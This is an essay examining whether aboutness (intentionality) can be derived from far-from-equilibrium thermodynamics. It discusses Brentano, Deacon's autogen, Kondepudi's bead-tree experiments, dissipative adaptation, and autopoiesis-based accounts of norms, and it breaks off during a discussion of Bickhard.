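# Whether intentionality can be derived from thermodynamic organisation or must be presupposed

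## What has to be derived, and from what

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that the harbour has frozen is about the harbour, and a fear of wolves is about wolves. An intention to act is only one of many mental states with this property, alongside beliefs, hopes, perceptions and regrets. Philosophers call what such a state represents its content. The content of the belief about the harbour is that the harbour has frozen. A state with content can be correct or mistaken, and this belief is mistaken if the harbour is open water.

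Brains have states that are about things, while puddles and rocks do not, though all are made of the same kinds of matter. Some theorists hope to explain the difference by the physics of systems far from equilibrium, such as living cells, which keep their order only while energy or matter flows through them. On this view, certain chemical arrangements work towards ends, an arrangement that maintains itself has standards by which events go well or badly for it, and a system with such standards can come to have states that are true or false of its surroundings. Critics answer that every version of this account relies on aboutness at some step. Judging between them requires knowing what the account must derive, what it may assume, and what would count as a derivation.

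### The features of aboutness

The modern discussion starts from Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), which claims that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself" and that no physical phenomenon does. The entry *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the passage into three theses. The first is that mental states point to things other than themselves. The second is that those things have what Brentano, borrowing from medieval philosophy, called "intentional inexistence". The third is that all and only mental states have intentionality, which makes it the mark of the mental. Anyone who attributes intentionality to a single cell must therefore either deny that only mental states have it or accept that the cell has a mind.

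Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that "inexistence", a term that is easily misread, literally meant existence in the mental act, and that in 1874 Brentano was not concerned with thoughts about nonexistent things such as unicorns. Brentano held that science studies only appearances, that appearances exist in the mind, and that psychology needed a way to distinguish its own appearances from those of physics. His thesis was not an attack on physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Crane blames that reading on later philosophers, including Willard Van Orman Quine. The problem of fitting aboutness into a physical world is usually named after Brentano, but it arose after his 1874 book.

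By 1911, thoughts about things that do not exist did trouble Brentano, who discussed them in an appendix to a new edition. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, and the same is true of a cause and its effect. But Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth, which does not exist. Brentano concluded that thinking of something may be only "quasi-relational". The explorer was looking for the water, not for an idea in his own mind, which he already had. Thoughts like his are awkward to explain physically, because a fountain that does not exist cannot have acted on anyone's brain. People also think about dinosaurs, which acted on things long ago, and about numbers, which on most views never act on anything.

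A related difficulty is explaining misrepresentation, in which a state has content but the content is false. Smoke means fire in the sense that there is no smoke without fire, but a liar or a confused person can use the word "fire" when nothing is burning. Fred Dretske, who tried to build aboutness out of information, began with devices such as a car's fuel gauge, whose needle carries information about the fuel because the two are lawfully correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a theory has trouble with misrepresentation. If carrying information simply is lawful correlation, a needle that has come loose from the fuel level carries no information about it, rather than false information.

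The remaining feature concerns names. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but Ava can rationally believe that the evening star is shining without believing that the morning star is. By contrast, if Lionel Jospin is the French prime minister, anyone who kicks Jospin kicks the French prime minister. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm turned this observation and the earlier ones into tests for sentences that report mental states. Neither such a sentence nor its negation determines whether the object of the mental state exists or whether the reported thought is true, and replacing one name of the object with another can make a true report false.

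These tests are imperfect. Knowledge is surely about something, but one can know only what is so, and reports of knowledge therefore fail the tests concerning existence and truth. Statements of natural law also resist substitution, though the regularities they describe are not about anything. Substitution fails to a small degree even for a compass. Polar bears live at the North Pole, but a compass that indicates the pole does not indicate where the bears live, because no law ties them to it. Minds draw finer distinctions than instruments do. Where a law links electric current to a voltage difference, a meter that indicates the current also indicates the voltage difference, but a student can believe in the current without having heard of voltage. These finer distinctions are therefore harder to explain than the fact that substitution sometimes fails.

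Printed words are also about things, and they can be false or name what does not exist. The usual reply is that words have only derived intentionality, which they get from the people who use them to express thoughts, whereas thoughts have original intentionality, which they have on their own. (Here "derived" means obtained from users, not explained by physics.) A thermodynamic theory has to explain the original kind. Explaining how a thermometer comes to be about temperature is easy if the explanation can mention the people who marked the scale. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two kinds because he holds that original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

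Quine agreed with Chisholm that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary", and concluded that either talk of beliefs and desires is indispensable and physicalism is false, or physicalism is true and such talk has no basis. Most physicalists have wanted to avoid both options. They have tried to explain intentionality in purely physical terms, which Dretske described as baking "a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". The thermodynamic proposal is one of these attempts.

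### Heat, order and flow

The entropy of a system measures how many microscopic arrangements of its parts are compatible with its large-scale state. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely arrangements and k is a constant. A drop of ink in a glass of water has far fewer possible arrangements than the same ink spread through the whole glass, so its entropy is lower. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. When it reaches its maximum, the system is at equilibrium and its large-scale state stops changing.

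A gradient is a difference in temperature, pressure or concentration from one place to another. While it lasts it can drive a flow, and the flow can do work. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available for work: at constant temperature and volume it is F = U − TS, with U the internal energy and T the absolute temperature. (Karl Friston's free energy principle, which comes up later, concerns a statistical quantity of the same name.)

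Take a shallow layer of oil between two horizontal plates and warm the lower one. At first the heat travels upwards by conduction, from molecule to molecule, and the oil stays still. The oil at the bottom expands as it warms and becomes lighter than the oil above it, so that any small parcel that happens to drift upwards tends to go on rising. Viscosity slows the parcel, and heat leaks out of it on the way. The balance between these tendencies is given by the Rayleigh number,

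Ra = gβ(T₁ − T₂)L³ / (να),

where g is gravitational acceleration, β the rate at which the oil expands with heat, T₁ and T₂ the temperatures of the lower and upper plates, L the depth of the layer, ν the viscosity of the oil relative to its density, and α the rate at which heat spreads through it. Below about 1,708 the disturbances die away. Above it the whole layer organises itself into convection cells, with warm oil rising in some places and cool oil sinking in others. In an open pan, where differences in surface tension also pull on the liquid, the cells often form a neat honeycomb of hexagons. Nobody cuts the hexagons into the oil.

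This does not break the second law, because the oil is not isolated. Suppose 100 joules of heat enter at 350 kelvin and leave at 300. The heat brings in 100/350, or about 0.29 joules per kelvin of entropy, and takes out 100/300, or about 0.33. The layer can keep its order as long as it exports more entropy than it imports. When the heating stops, the convection cells vanish. Ilya Prigogine named such patterns dissipative structures. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Order from disorder led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), contrasted them with crystals, which can keep their structure in isolation.

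Self-organising patterns that depend on heating do nothing to maintain it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, stress that patterns of this sort hasten the loss of the gradient that sustains them. Their form depends on the material and the outside disturbance, and there is no individual "self" behind it. The paper proposes the autogen as a candidate for something more. It is a hypothetical molecular system in which two self-organising processes preserve each other.

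### Ends, norms, information and content

A bacterium is a better test case than a pan of oil because it is alive and moves from place to place. *Escherichia coli* swims by turning a bundle of corkscrew-shaped filaments. It runs roughly straight for about a second, then some of its motors reverse, the bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles before setting off in a new and largely random direction. Receptors on its surface bind sugar molecules, and a slower chemical change in the receptors records how much sugar they were binding a few seconds earlier. If binding has increased since then, the motors reverse less often and the run lasts longer. If it has decreased, the cell tumbles sooner. The cell never steers, but on average it moves up the sugar gradient. To say that the bacterium is looking for food and takes the sugar to lie ahead is to combine four things that need not occur together.

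An end state is merely where a process tends to finish. A thrown stone comes to rest, and sugar spreads evenly through tea. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call such processes terminal. They run until no further change in that direction is possible, and nothing counts as success for them. In target-directed processes, which Deacon and García-Valdecasas regard as the only genuinely purposive ones, work from a local source brings things to a state they would not otherwise have settled in, as when someone lifts a box onto a shelf. A thermostat does work of this kind, or at least switches it on, to hold a room at 18 degrees, but that temperature benefits the householder rather than the thermostat.

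Here, a norm is a standard by which a process can go well or badly for the system itself. If the bacterium finds no food it will starve, and many people would say that this is bad for the bacterium in a way that no temperature is bad for a thermostat. But a system can have a norm without being about anything. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but neither a working heart nor a failing one represents anything. Ruth Millikan, whose theory ties content to biological function, accordingly treats having a function as necessary but not sufficient for aboutness.

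Not every correlation matters to the thing that carries it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, which foresters use, but the tree's growth doesn't depend on that information. Information for a system is a correlation with its surroundings that affects how the system works. The correlation between the bacterium's receptors and the sugar outside is information for the bacterium, because the cell wanders when that correlation is disrupted.

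Content can be true or false. Certain molecules that resemble a sugar bind to the same receptors and attract the cell, although it cannot feed on them. We could describe this as the receptors misrepresenting the molecule as sugar, which attributes content to them, or as a failure of a mechanism that usually benefits the cell, which does not. If the receptors do have content, it might concern sugar, food, or whatever fits the receptor. As in the morning-star problem, these are different contents even where they pick out the same molecules. Tyler Burge has objected in general to equating misrepresentation with failure of biological function, because failing at a function is a practical failure and being false is not. For example, a rabbit that runs at every rustle is usually wrong that a fox is there, but running may still help it live longer.

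### What "derive" can mean

In the strictest sense, deriving facts about intentionality from thermodynamics means showing that the thermodynamic facts entail them by virtue of the concepts involved. Someone who understood the concepts and knew all the physical facts could then work out by reasoning alone which systems have states about which things. Bedau gives a simple example from geometry in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. If every point of a figure is the same distance from a given point, it follows that the figure is a circle.

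Chemists discovered by investigation that water is H₂O, which they could not have learned by reflecting on the word "water". The identity was accepted because the molecule's structure explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. A theorist might likewise propose that being about sugar is a certain physical organisation, and ask that the proposal be judged by what it explains. Being able to conceive of that organisation without aboutness would then not refute the proposal, just as being able to conceive of water without hydrogen does not refute chemistry. The theorist would still have to explain how a state can be in error, how it can be about something absent, and why its content is as fine-grained as it is.

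Many writers in this field prefer to say that intentionality emerges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Emergent Properties* explains emergence as dependence combined with autonomy. A tornado, for example, depends on its dust and air but has its own behaviour, which one can study without particle physics. Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) recognises exactly two forms that fit the cases of interest, Weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism, and Strong emergence, which is not.

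Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, classifies emergent facts by whether they can be deduced from lower-level ones. Weakly emergent facts are surprising given the lower-level rules but still follow from them. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, moving patterns called gliders appear that few people would have predicted, but anyone patient enough can deduce them. Bedau prefers a definition that leaves out surprise, on which a fact is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale facts only by simulating the system step by step. If aboutness emerges weakly, it can be derived, though the derivation may be long.

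Strongly emergent facts, in Chalmers's sense, do not follow from the lower-level facts even in principle. Connecting the two levels would take an additional fundamental law, similar to what C. D. Broad called a trans-ordinal law in 1925. If aboutness emerged strongly from far-from-equilibrium chemistry, it could still appear whenever the chemistry does, but it would not follow from physics alone, and the extra law would mention aboutness explicitly. Chalmers accepts consciousness as the only clear case of strong emergence, and expects all other high-level facts to follow from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in current science.

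### What "presuppose" can mean

The charge that a derivation presupposes intentionality can also mean several things. In the simplest case, one of the premises already contains aboutness. Words such as "signal", "recognise", "interpret" and "record" can introduce it unnoticed, and the test is whether one can replace them without losing a step of the argument. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, describing how an ordinary virus multiplies, write that the infected cell "mistakes it for its own". Taken literally, this attributes a false belief to the cell. The argument doesn't depend on that wording, because one can say instead that the cell's machinery copies viral and native sequences alike. If no such paraphrase is available, the premise assumes what the argument is supposed to derive.

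A derivation can pass this test and still depend on the modeller's choices. The modeller has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to track and over what period, and what counts as the system persisting. For the bacterium, the modeller could treat either the single cell or the whole colony as the system, and measure survival over a minute or a hundred generations. If what the cell's states are about changes with each choice, the aboutness may be observer-relative, meaning that the cell has it only under somebody's description.

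Finally, every explanation comes from someone who already has thoughts about things. In most sciences this causes no problem. A meteorologist has to think in order to explain a storm, but it does not follow that storms contain thoughts. Whether it causes a problem when explaining how anything can have thoughts about things is a separate dispute, which does not depend on the wording of any premise or the details of any model.

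A causal loop within a system is not in itself a presupposition of any of these kinds. Accounts of living organisation contain many such loops. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, for example, appeal to processes that produce each other's boundary conditions, the outside circumstances each one needs in order to run. An explanation is circular when one has to grant its conclusion in order to accept its premises, and an explanation that describes a causal loop need not require this. In a candle flame, heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour supplies the heat. Each stage is a separate event, later than the one that caused it, and a chemist can describe every stage without assuming that the candle is alight at the moment to be explained. How the loop started still has to be explained separately, in the candle's case by a match.

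## Deacon's chemical model of end-directed processes

The first step is to explain how chemistry can give rise to ends. Physics can predict where a falling cannonball will land, but not where a pigeon dropped beside it will go. Quanta Magazine (2017) uses this contrast to illustrate that living things obey physical laws but do not seem predictable from them, because they have goals. Explaining the pigeon's flight by the roof where it later settles appears to put the cause after the effect, and Spinoza rejected purposes in nature for that reason. A physical theory of ends therefore has to identify something in a system's present state that makes a certain future state more likely, without also counting the cannonball's fall as end-directed.

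Terrence Deacon, a biological anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed such a theory in the book *Incomplete Nature* (2011) and restated it in the 2023 paper with Miguel García-Valdecasas.

### Absence, constraint and three levels

A purpose concerns a goal not yet reached, and a thought may concern something far away or nonexistent. Deacon considers this relation to something missing the defining property of life and mind, and coins the word "ententional" for whatever has it, from the function of an enzyme to a human belief. Because the word covers both having an end and being about something, applying it to a simple chemical system cannot settle whether the first leads to the second. Logan (2012), in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon’s Incomplete Nature*, quotes Deacon's promise to "start without any hint of teleos and end up with it", which means not assuming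 purposes at the outset.

In Deacon's theory, constraint is the physical counterpart of absence. A system is constrained when it varies less than it otherwise could. In a car engine, the gas from burning fuel would expand in every direction, but the cylinder lets it expand in only one, so it moves the piston. The cylinder supplies none of the energy, but without it the explosion would do no useful work. Making a cylinder also takes work, which is done in a factory. A living cell has no outside factory, so it must build its membranes and enzymes with work that its existing membranes and enzymes make possible.

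Deacon goes further and holds that constraints are not material, since they consist in what does not happen, and that such absences have causal power. The engine example doesn't require causation by absences, because the cylinder wall is present and an engineer can explain the piston's motion by the forces the wall exerts. The chemical model is also intelligible without causation by absences, so one can judge it separately from that claim. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn both reviewed Deacon's book critically.

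*Incomplete Nature* arranges physical processes in three levels. At the lowest level, which Deacon calls homeodynamic or simply thermodynamic, differences even out, as when hot tea cools to room temperature. At the morphodynamic level, a steady flow of energy generates order, as in the convection cells in heated oil. Deacon defines the highest level, the teleodynamic, as an organisation "that exists because of the consequences of its continuance". The book's central hypothesis is that every teleodynamic process depends on morphodynamic ones, which in turn depend on thermodynamic ones. Deacon therefore has to show how teleodynamic processes can arise from morphodynamic ones.

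Most biologists would instead explain end-directed processes by natural selection. Bacteria have sugar receptors because ancestors with such receptors left more descendants, an explanation that doesn't refer to purpose. Deacon and García-Valdecasas object that selection works only on things that already multiply, and that multiplying takes chemical work organised to that end. They conclude that end-directed organisation had to come before selection. The objection does not establish this, because although selection presupposes reproduction, reproduction need not have a purpose. When a growing crystal breaks in a solution rich in its ingredients, each fragment can grow into a new crystal, and nobody supposes that crystals aim to multiply. The objection does justify looking for the source of ends in the organisation of a single system as well as in the history of a population.

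### Why self-organisation is not enough

Deacon and García-Valdecasas distinguish terminal from target-directed processes, and they class the cannonball's fall as terminal. The work in a target-directed process does not have to oppose the second law. Sugar spreads through tea anyway, for example, and stirring only speeds this up. On their account, stirring still counts as target-directed because it changes what would otherwise have happened and because the change benefits someone. The first condition is physical, but the second is not obviously so, since a complete record of the work done on the tea would not show who benefits.

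Self-organising patterns such as convection cells also count as terminal. They use up their gradient, their form depends on outside conditions and materials, and they cannot replicate. A convection pattern can spread by disturbing neighbouring oil, but no part of the oil stores the pattern, so a cupful poured into a cold pan carries no trace of it.

The claim that such patterns use up their gradient draws on the maximum entropy production principle, the hypothesis that a system far from equilibrium settles into whatever pattern produces entropy fastest, within the limits of its materials. It is not a general law. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, give the counterexample of an ordinary resistor connected to a constant voltage. Its rate of entropy production is

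Σ = VI / T,

where V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. The current warms the resistor, the warmth raises its resistance, and the current falls. With I falling and T rising, entropy production goes down, where the principle predicts that it should go up. Close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces driving them, a theorem of Prigogine's even implies that steady states produce entropy at the minimum rate that the conditions allow.

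Deacon and García-Valdecasas do not need the principle. Their argument requires only that convection carry heat faster than conduction would, whether or not it is the fastest arrangement possible. If the heater and cooler are switched off and the oil is left between a warm slab and a cold one, the convection cells will bring the slabs to the same temperature sooner than conduction alone would, and then disappear.

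### How the autogen would work

The autogen is supposed to escape these limits by joining two terminal processes so that each stops the other from running to completion. Deacon and García-Valdecasas also call it an "autogenic virus" because its shell resembles a virus's protein shell, or capsid. An ordinary virus relies on a host cell to copy its genes and make its shell, but an autogen has no genes or host, so its contents have to reproduce themselves and make the shell through much simpler chemistry.

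Suppose that a pool contains suitable raw molecules, or substrates, and a few molecules of two catalysts, A and B. Catalyst A speeds up the reaction that turns substrates into B, and B speeds up the reaction that makes A. Neither catalyst gets used up, so more of one leads to more of the other. Meanwhile both drift away through the water. Deacon and García-Valdecasas give no equations, but the simplest ones that fit their description are

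da/dt = ksb − δa and db/dt = ksa − δb,

where a and b are the concentrations of the two catalysts in a small region, s is the concentration of substrate, k measures how fast the reactions run, and δ measures how fast the catalysts drift away. Adding the equations gives

d(a + b)/dt = (ks − δ)(a + b).

While ks is larger than δ, the catalysts multiply exponentially. But they consume substrate as they multiply, so unless fresh substrate arrives quickly enough, s falls until ks is smaller than δ. The catalysts then disperse faster than they form, and the cycle dies out, which is the terminal state of reciprocal catalysis.

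Now suppose that one of the reactions also releases a by-product, C, whose molecules fit together edge to edge into a closed shell. Shells grow when C is plentiful, because molecules then attach to the edge faster than they fall off. A growing shell removes C from the water around it, and without a fresh supply, attachment and detachment may balance before the shell closes. This is less likely near the catalysts, because the catalytic cycle keeps producing C. Shells therefore tend to form where A and B are most concentrated, and a shell that closes there is likely to enclose some of both.

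Once the shell closes, catalysis stops because new substrate cannot get in. The shell also keeps the catalysts together and leaves the substrate outside unconsumed. The particle is now inert but contains everything needed to restart the process. If heat or a collision later breaks the shell in a place with enough substrate, A and B begin to multiply again, C accumulates, and a new shell forms. Few of the original molecules need to remain. If the contents scatter before new shells close, two or more autogens may form from one.

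The rate equations also imply that repair fails if the shell breaks where ks is smaller than δ. The catalysts then drift away and that autogen is gone. Nothing in the basic design makes the shell more likely to break where substrate is abundant, and an autogen can't move towards substrate, so repair depends on the shell happening to break where there is enough substrate.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that such a system could evolve, because its copies could inherit a change in its organisation and later changes could build on it. They also suggest that quite different materials could support the same organisation. They describe two linked self-organising processes as both necessary and minimally sufficient for purposive causation, but a single model could at most show that these processes are sufficient. Showing that they are necessary would require ruling out every other way of producing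 purposive causation.

The two processes are less alike than Deacon and García-Valdecasas imply when they describe both as self-organising and far from equilibrium. Reciprocal catalysis fits that description while substrate lasts. Shell assembly, by their own account, resembles crystal growth and ends when attachment balances detachment, so it is a system relaxing towards equilibrium. The finished shell, like a crystal and unlike a convection cell, needs no flow of energy to hold it together, which is why a closed autogen can persist while inactive.

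Both component processes are common in living things, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas call the autogen "potentially realizable" and the claim about it testable. Their paper reports neither a laboratory synthesis nor a computer simulation, so the case that an autogen would repair and copy itself rests on reasoning about known kinds of chemistry. Making one would require a single set of reactions to produce two mutually supporting catalysts and a shell molecule in the same solution and at compatible rates. The shells would trap too few catalysts if they closed too early, and none if they closed after the catalysts were gone.

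### Experiments with structures that move towards energy

Some much simpler systems exist that already behave a little like organisms. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, into a 15-centimetre dish with 60 millilitres of viscous oil. They fixed a source electrode about 4 centimetres above the oil and an earthed metal ring in the dish, and applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts between them. The current was only 25 to 100 millionths of an ampere, and the oil's temperature varied by less than a tenth of a degree.

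When the voltage is high enough, the beads leave the middle of the dish and join into strings. One string reaches the ring, the current jumps, and a branching tree forms that sways and can slide along the ring. The trees differ in shape from trial to trial, but at a given voltage they reach nearly the same rate of entropy production. At 26,000 volts, 60 microamperes and 295 kelvin, for example, the rate (VI/T) is about 5.3 millijoules per kelvin per second.

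To test whether the sliding had a direction, Kondepudi and colleagues moved the source electrode off centre, so that some parts of the ring would carry more current than others. They used two plastic gates to confine a branchless tree to a part with less current, where it moved back and forth between the gates. When they opened a gate, the tree moved to a part with more current. They also tilted the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which pushed a tree out of its usual place, and the tree returned once the dish was level again. In another trial, they coated part of the ring with a high-resistance material. A tree slid up to the edge of the coating and backed away.

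The experimenters also arranged 20 beads by hand into trees of various lengths. A single tree of 20 beads drew the most current, and ten trees of 2 beads drew the least. When they tilted the dish to break up the shorter trees, the beads tended to rejoin as longer ones. A tree that lost a branch grew another, sometimes in a different shape, and the current recovered.

Kondepudi and colleagues call this "energy-seeking" behaviour and describe it as evolution towards higher rates of entropy production. Since they held the voltage constant and the temperature barely changed, entropy production in these experiments is just the current multiplied by a fixed number. They acknowledge that they could have used current or resistance instead, but prefer entropy production because it applies to all systems out of equilibrium. The experiments show that the trees move towards places where more current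 flows, but cannot show that entropy production, as distinct from current, explains the movement.

In 2015 there was no theory of why the current rises. Later work from this line of research explains parts of the behaviour by ordinary electrical forces. *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures* describes how charge from the source collects on the beads and turns them into dipoles (objects with a positive and a negative end), which the ring attracts. Charge also builds up on the surface of the oil and drains away through the tree, and the paper attributes the swaying to this cycle. *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure* likewise treats the formation of trees as a result of electrodynamic forces. These explanations mention no goal, but that alone does not rule one out, since the movements of a bacterium also have a mechanical explanation.

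A chemical version uses irregular pellets of benzoquinone, a solid organic compound, floating on water. Kondepudi and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that the dissolving compound changes the surface tension around each pellet, which propels it. The pellets gather into a flock, which tends to move into water containing less dissolved benzoquinone, where the pellets dissolve faster. The flock also moves towards a hot probe and away from a cold one. If one pellet contains a little iron, a magnet too weak to have much effect on a lone pellet can hold the whole flock beneath it.

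Kondepudi and colleagues compare the pellets' movements to foraging. But an animal that forages replaces what it has used up, whereas a pellet that moves to where it dissolves faster disappears sooner. A flock that stays under a magnet gains nothing by it. Bead trees are a better case, because the current a tree draws helps to hold it together. But a tree makes none of its beads, and it falls apart when the experimenters turn off the voltage.

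De Bari, Dixon and Kondepudi, in *Thermodynamics, organisms and behaviour* (2023), write that organisms differ from non-living systems in showing "intentionality or goal-directed behaviour", as if these were the same thing. The bead trees are a good reason to distinguish them. After a disturbance, a tree returns to the place of highest current, which one may call its goal. But nothing in the experiments suggests that any state of the tree is about that place, or could be wrong about where it is.

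A bead tree moves towards its energy source but cannot survive without it, whereas an autogen would survive a shortage as long as its shell held, but could not move towards a supply. *Foraging Dynamics and Entropy Production in a Simulated Proto-Cell* describes a computer model of a chemical system that forages, though that system is a dissipative structure and not an autogen.

### Dissipative adaptation

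The physicist Jeremy England has proposed a more general reason why driven matter might come to look adapted to its surroundings. Kondepudi and colleagues regard their bead trees as consistent with it. The proposal, known as dissipative adaptation, starts from a relation in statistical physics. Suppose that some molecules in contact with surroundings at temperature T go through a sequence of changes and release heat Q. For a given starting and finishing arrangement,

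P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT),

where P(forward) is the probability of the sequence, P(reverse) is the probability of the same sequence run backwards, with any outside driving force also reversed, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is 20 times kT, the forward sequence is nearly 500 million times as probable as its reverse.

When an outside source, such as light or vibration, pushes on a collection of particles, some arrangements absorb energy from it better than others. The absorbed energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and once they have released that energy as heat, they are unlikely to retrace their path. Over many such steps, the particles may end up in arrangements they reached by absorbing energy well. An observer could think these arrangements were designed for that source.

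The relation does not guarantee this. It compares a sequence with its reverse and does not determine which of two forward sequences is more probable. A sequence that would release a great deal of heat may never begin because its energy barrier is too high. Absorbing energy well can also destroy a system, as when a wine glass resonates with a singer's note, takes in more energy than the glasses around it, and shatters.

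Even where the effect occurs, it explains a fit between a structure and a source of energy, which does not imply that the structure does anything to keep itself going. Deacon's model aims to explain this self-maintenance, for which the amount of energy a system dissipates matters less than whether the system produces the conditions it depends on.

### Whether the direction comes from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock doubt that a system needs any special inner organisation to have a goal. Their *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024) identifies goal-directed behaviour by persistence, a tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, a tendency to find the path from different starting points. A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient has both. So does a homing torpedo, which picks up the sound of a ship wherever it starts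 and corrects its course when a current carries it aside.

McShea and Babcock explain this with field theory, the idea that something larger surrounds the moving object and guides it. The torpedo is guided by the sound spreading from the ship, and the bacterium by the sugar gradient. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the pile in a straight line by using the Milky Way as a fixed reference. The beetle's nerves and legs turn its body, but they contain no information about which way is straight. On this view, a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is also goal-directed, with gravity as the field, and so is a hurricane. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The beetle is far more goal-directed than the ball in the bowl because it has many layers of guidance nested inside it and the ball has none.

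McShea and Babcock hold that the field directing a process is always external to whatever it directs. Development seems to be a difficulty for this theory, because an embryo appears to guide itself. They answer that the guidance comes from chemical gradients that many cells produce together. These gradients are inside the embryo but outside each cell, and "internal" and "external" make sense only relative to a level.

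Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree that every causal tendency results from outside influences and that positing a purposive essence inside organisms would explain nothing. But in reply to an earlier statement of field theory, they argue that in an autogen each component process supplies the outside influences that the other needs, so the direction comes from outside each process but from inside the autogen as a whole. Catalysis provides the high concentration of C that makes a shell grow, and the shell encloses the catalysts and keeps them together.

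This is very close to what McShea and Babcock say about embryos, so the two sides largely agree about location, but they disagree about whether a ball rolling in a bowl has a goal. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as purposive because it ignores the difference between terminal and targeted ones. McShea and Babcock can reply that a wide definition is useful because it allows simple goal-directedness to exist before life and grow more complex by degrees. Their definition may well be the better description of behaviour, but it is less useful as a first step towards aboutness. If rolling downhill is enough for having a goal, then having a goal brings a system hardly any closer to having standards of its own, and nearly all of the explanation must come from later steps.

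### An end or a resting place

The most obvious objection to the autogen is that its supposed target is a state in which nothing happens. A closed autogen does no work and exchanges no matter with its surroundings. It stays as it is because its shell is stable, much as the ball stays at the bottom of the bowl. The closing of the shell therefore looks like a terminal process, one that runs until no further change in its direction is possible.

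Deacon and García-Valdecasas would answer that the closed state differs from where either process would have ended alone. Catalysis alone would have continued until the substrate ran low and the catalysts dispersed, but the shell stops it while free energy is still available outside. But many lifeless things also stop short of equilibrium. Nobody would say that a diamond has the end of remaining a diamond, yet it is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, and lasts only because its carbon atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier to rearrange themselves.

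A broken diamond stays broken. The crystals that regrow from fragments come closer to an autogen, because they restore their form with new material and can multiply, but they only collect ingredients that are already in the solution. An autogen would produce its own catalysts and shell molecules from different starting materials, and each product would help to maintain the conditions for making the others. This mutual production distinguishes the autogen from the crystal. It belongs to the whole cycle of breaking, rebuilding and closing, so a closed particle by itself is no more end-directed than a diamond.

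Over the whole cycle, the autogen has an end in a modest sense. Its organisation tends to restore itself, and a given catalyst is present partly because catalysts of that type helped to rebuild an earlier shell. This does not require a future state to act on the present, so Spinoza's worry does not apply. Deacon and García-Valdecasas also claim that the target is of "intrinsic value" to the autogen, which acts on its own behalf, and that it re-presents a possible future form. The chemistry supports the tendency to rebuild, but it does not yet give a reason to think that rebuilding is good for the autogen, any more than regrowth is good for a crystal.

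## How self-maintenance could give rise to norms

Rebuilding would be good for an autogen only if something about the autogen made its continued existence count as success. Theorists who look for such a standard in physical organisation usually start with the living cell, which must keep working to survive. They argue that when a system exists only because of what it does, its continued existence is the standard for judging what it does.

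### Self-production

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the organisation they thought all living things share. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes and the boundary around them. For example, a cell's enzymes make the fats of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

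Maturana and Varela called autopoietic systems "purposeless" and held that purposes belong to an observer's descriptions. Varela later changed his mind, as García-Valdecasas recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), and his posthumous paper with Andreas Weber attributes "intrinsic teleology" to life.

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that self-production supplies only an all-or-nothing norm, because a system either goes on producing itself or does not. Suppose that a cell needs at least 200 molecules of a certain protein to keep its membrane in repair. If x is the number of molecules, p the rate at which the cell makes them and L their average lifetime, then

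dx/dt = p − x/L.

If p is 10 a minute and L is 60 minutes, the number settles at pL = 600. If a food shortage cuts p to 3 a minute, the number falls towards 180 and drops below 200 after about three hours. Until then the membrane holds and the cell still produces itself, so by the all-or-nothing standard nothing has gone wrong.

Di Paolo therefore added a requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that move it towards the limit of its survival and changes that move it away from it, and its responses tend to turn it back from the limit. An adaptive cell might switch to another food within the three hours. Di Paolo also wanted to derive norms from purely descriptive definitions that didn't include purposes.

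A system may be able to do better or worse without adaptivity, however. A cell that fails to respond to the shortage is still worse off than before, since it is now three hours from breakdown. People can likewise be ill before any part of the body has reacted to the illness. A system can be closer to or further from its limit whether or not it responds. With adaptivity, the difference between doing well and doing badly also affects what the system does next.

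### The flame and the bacterium

The philosopher Mark Bickhard draws a similar distinction between a candle flame and a bacterium. He calls the flame self-maintaining because it vaporises its own wax and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off the exhaust. But the flame has only one way of maintaining itself, so when oxygen runs low it carries on in the same way until it goes out.

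The bacterium, by contrast, keeps swimming when that takes it towards more sugar and tumbles when it doesn't. Bickhard calls such a system recursively self-maintaining because it maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change. He also bases an account of representation on this switching.

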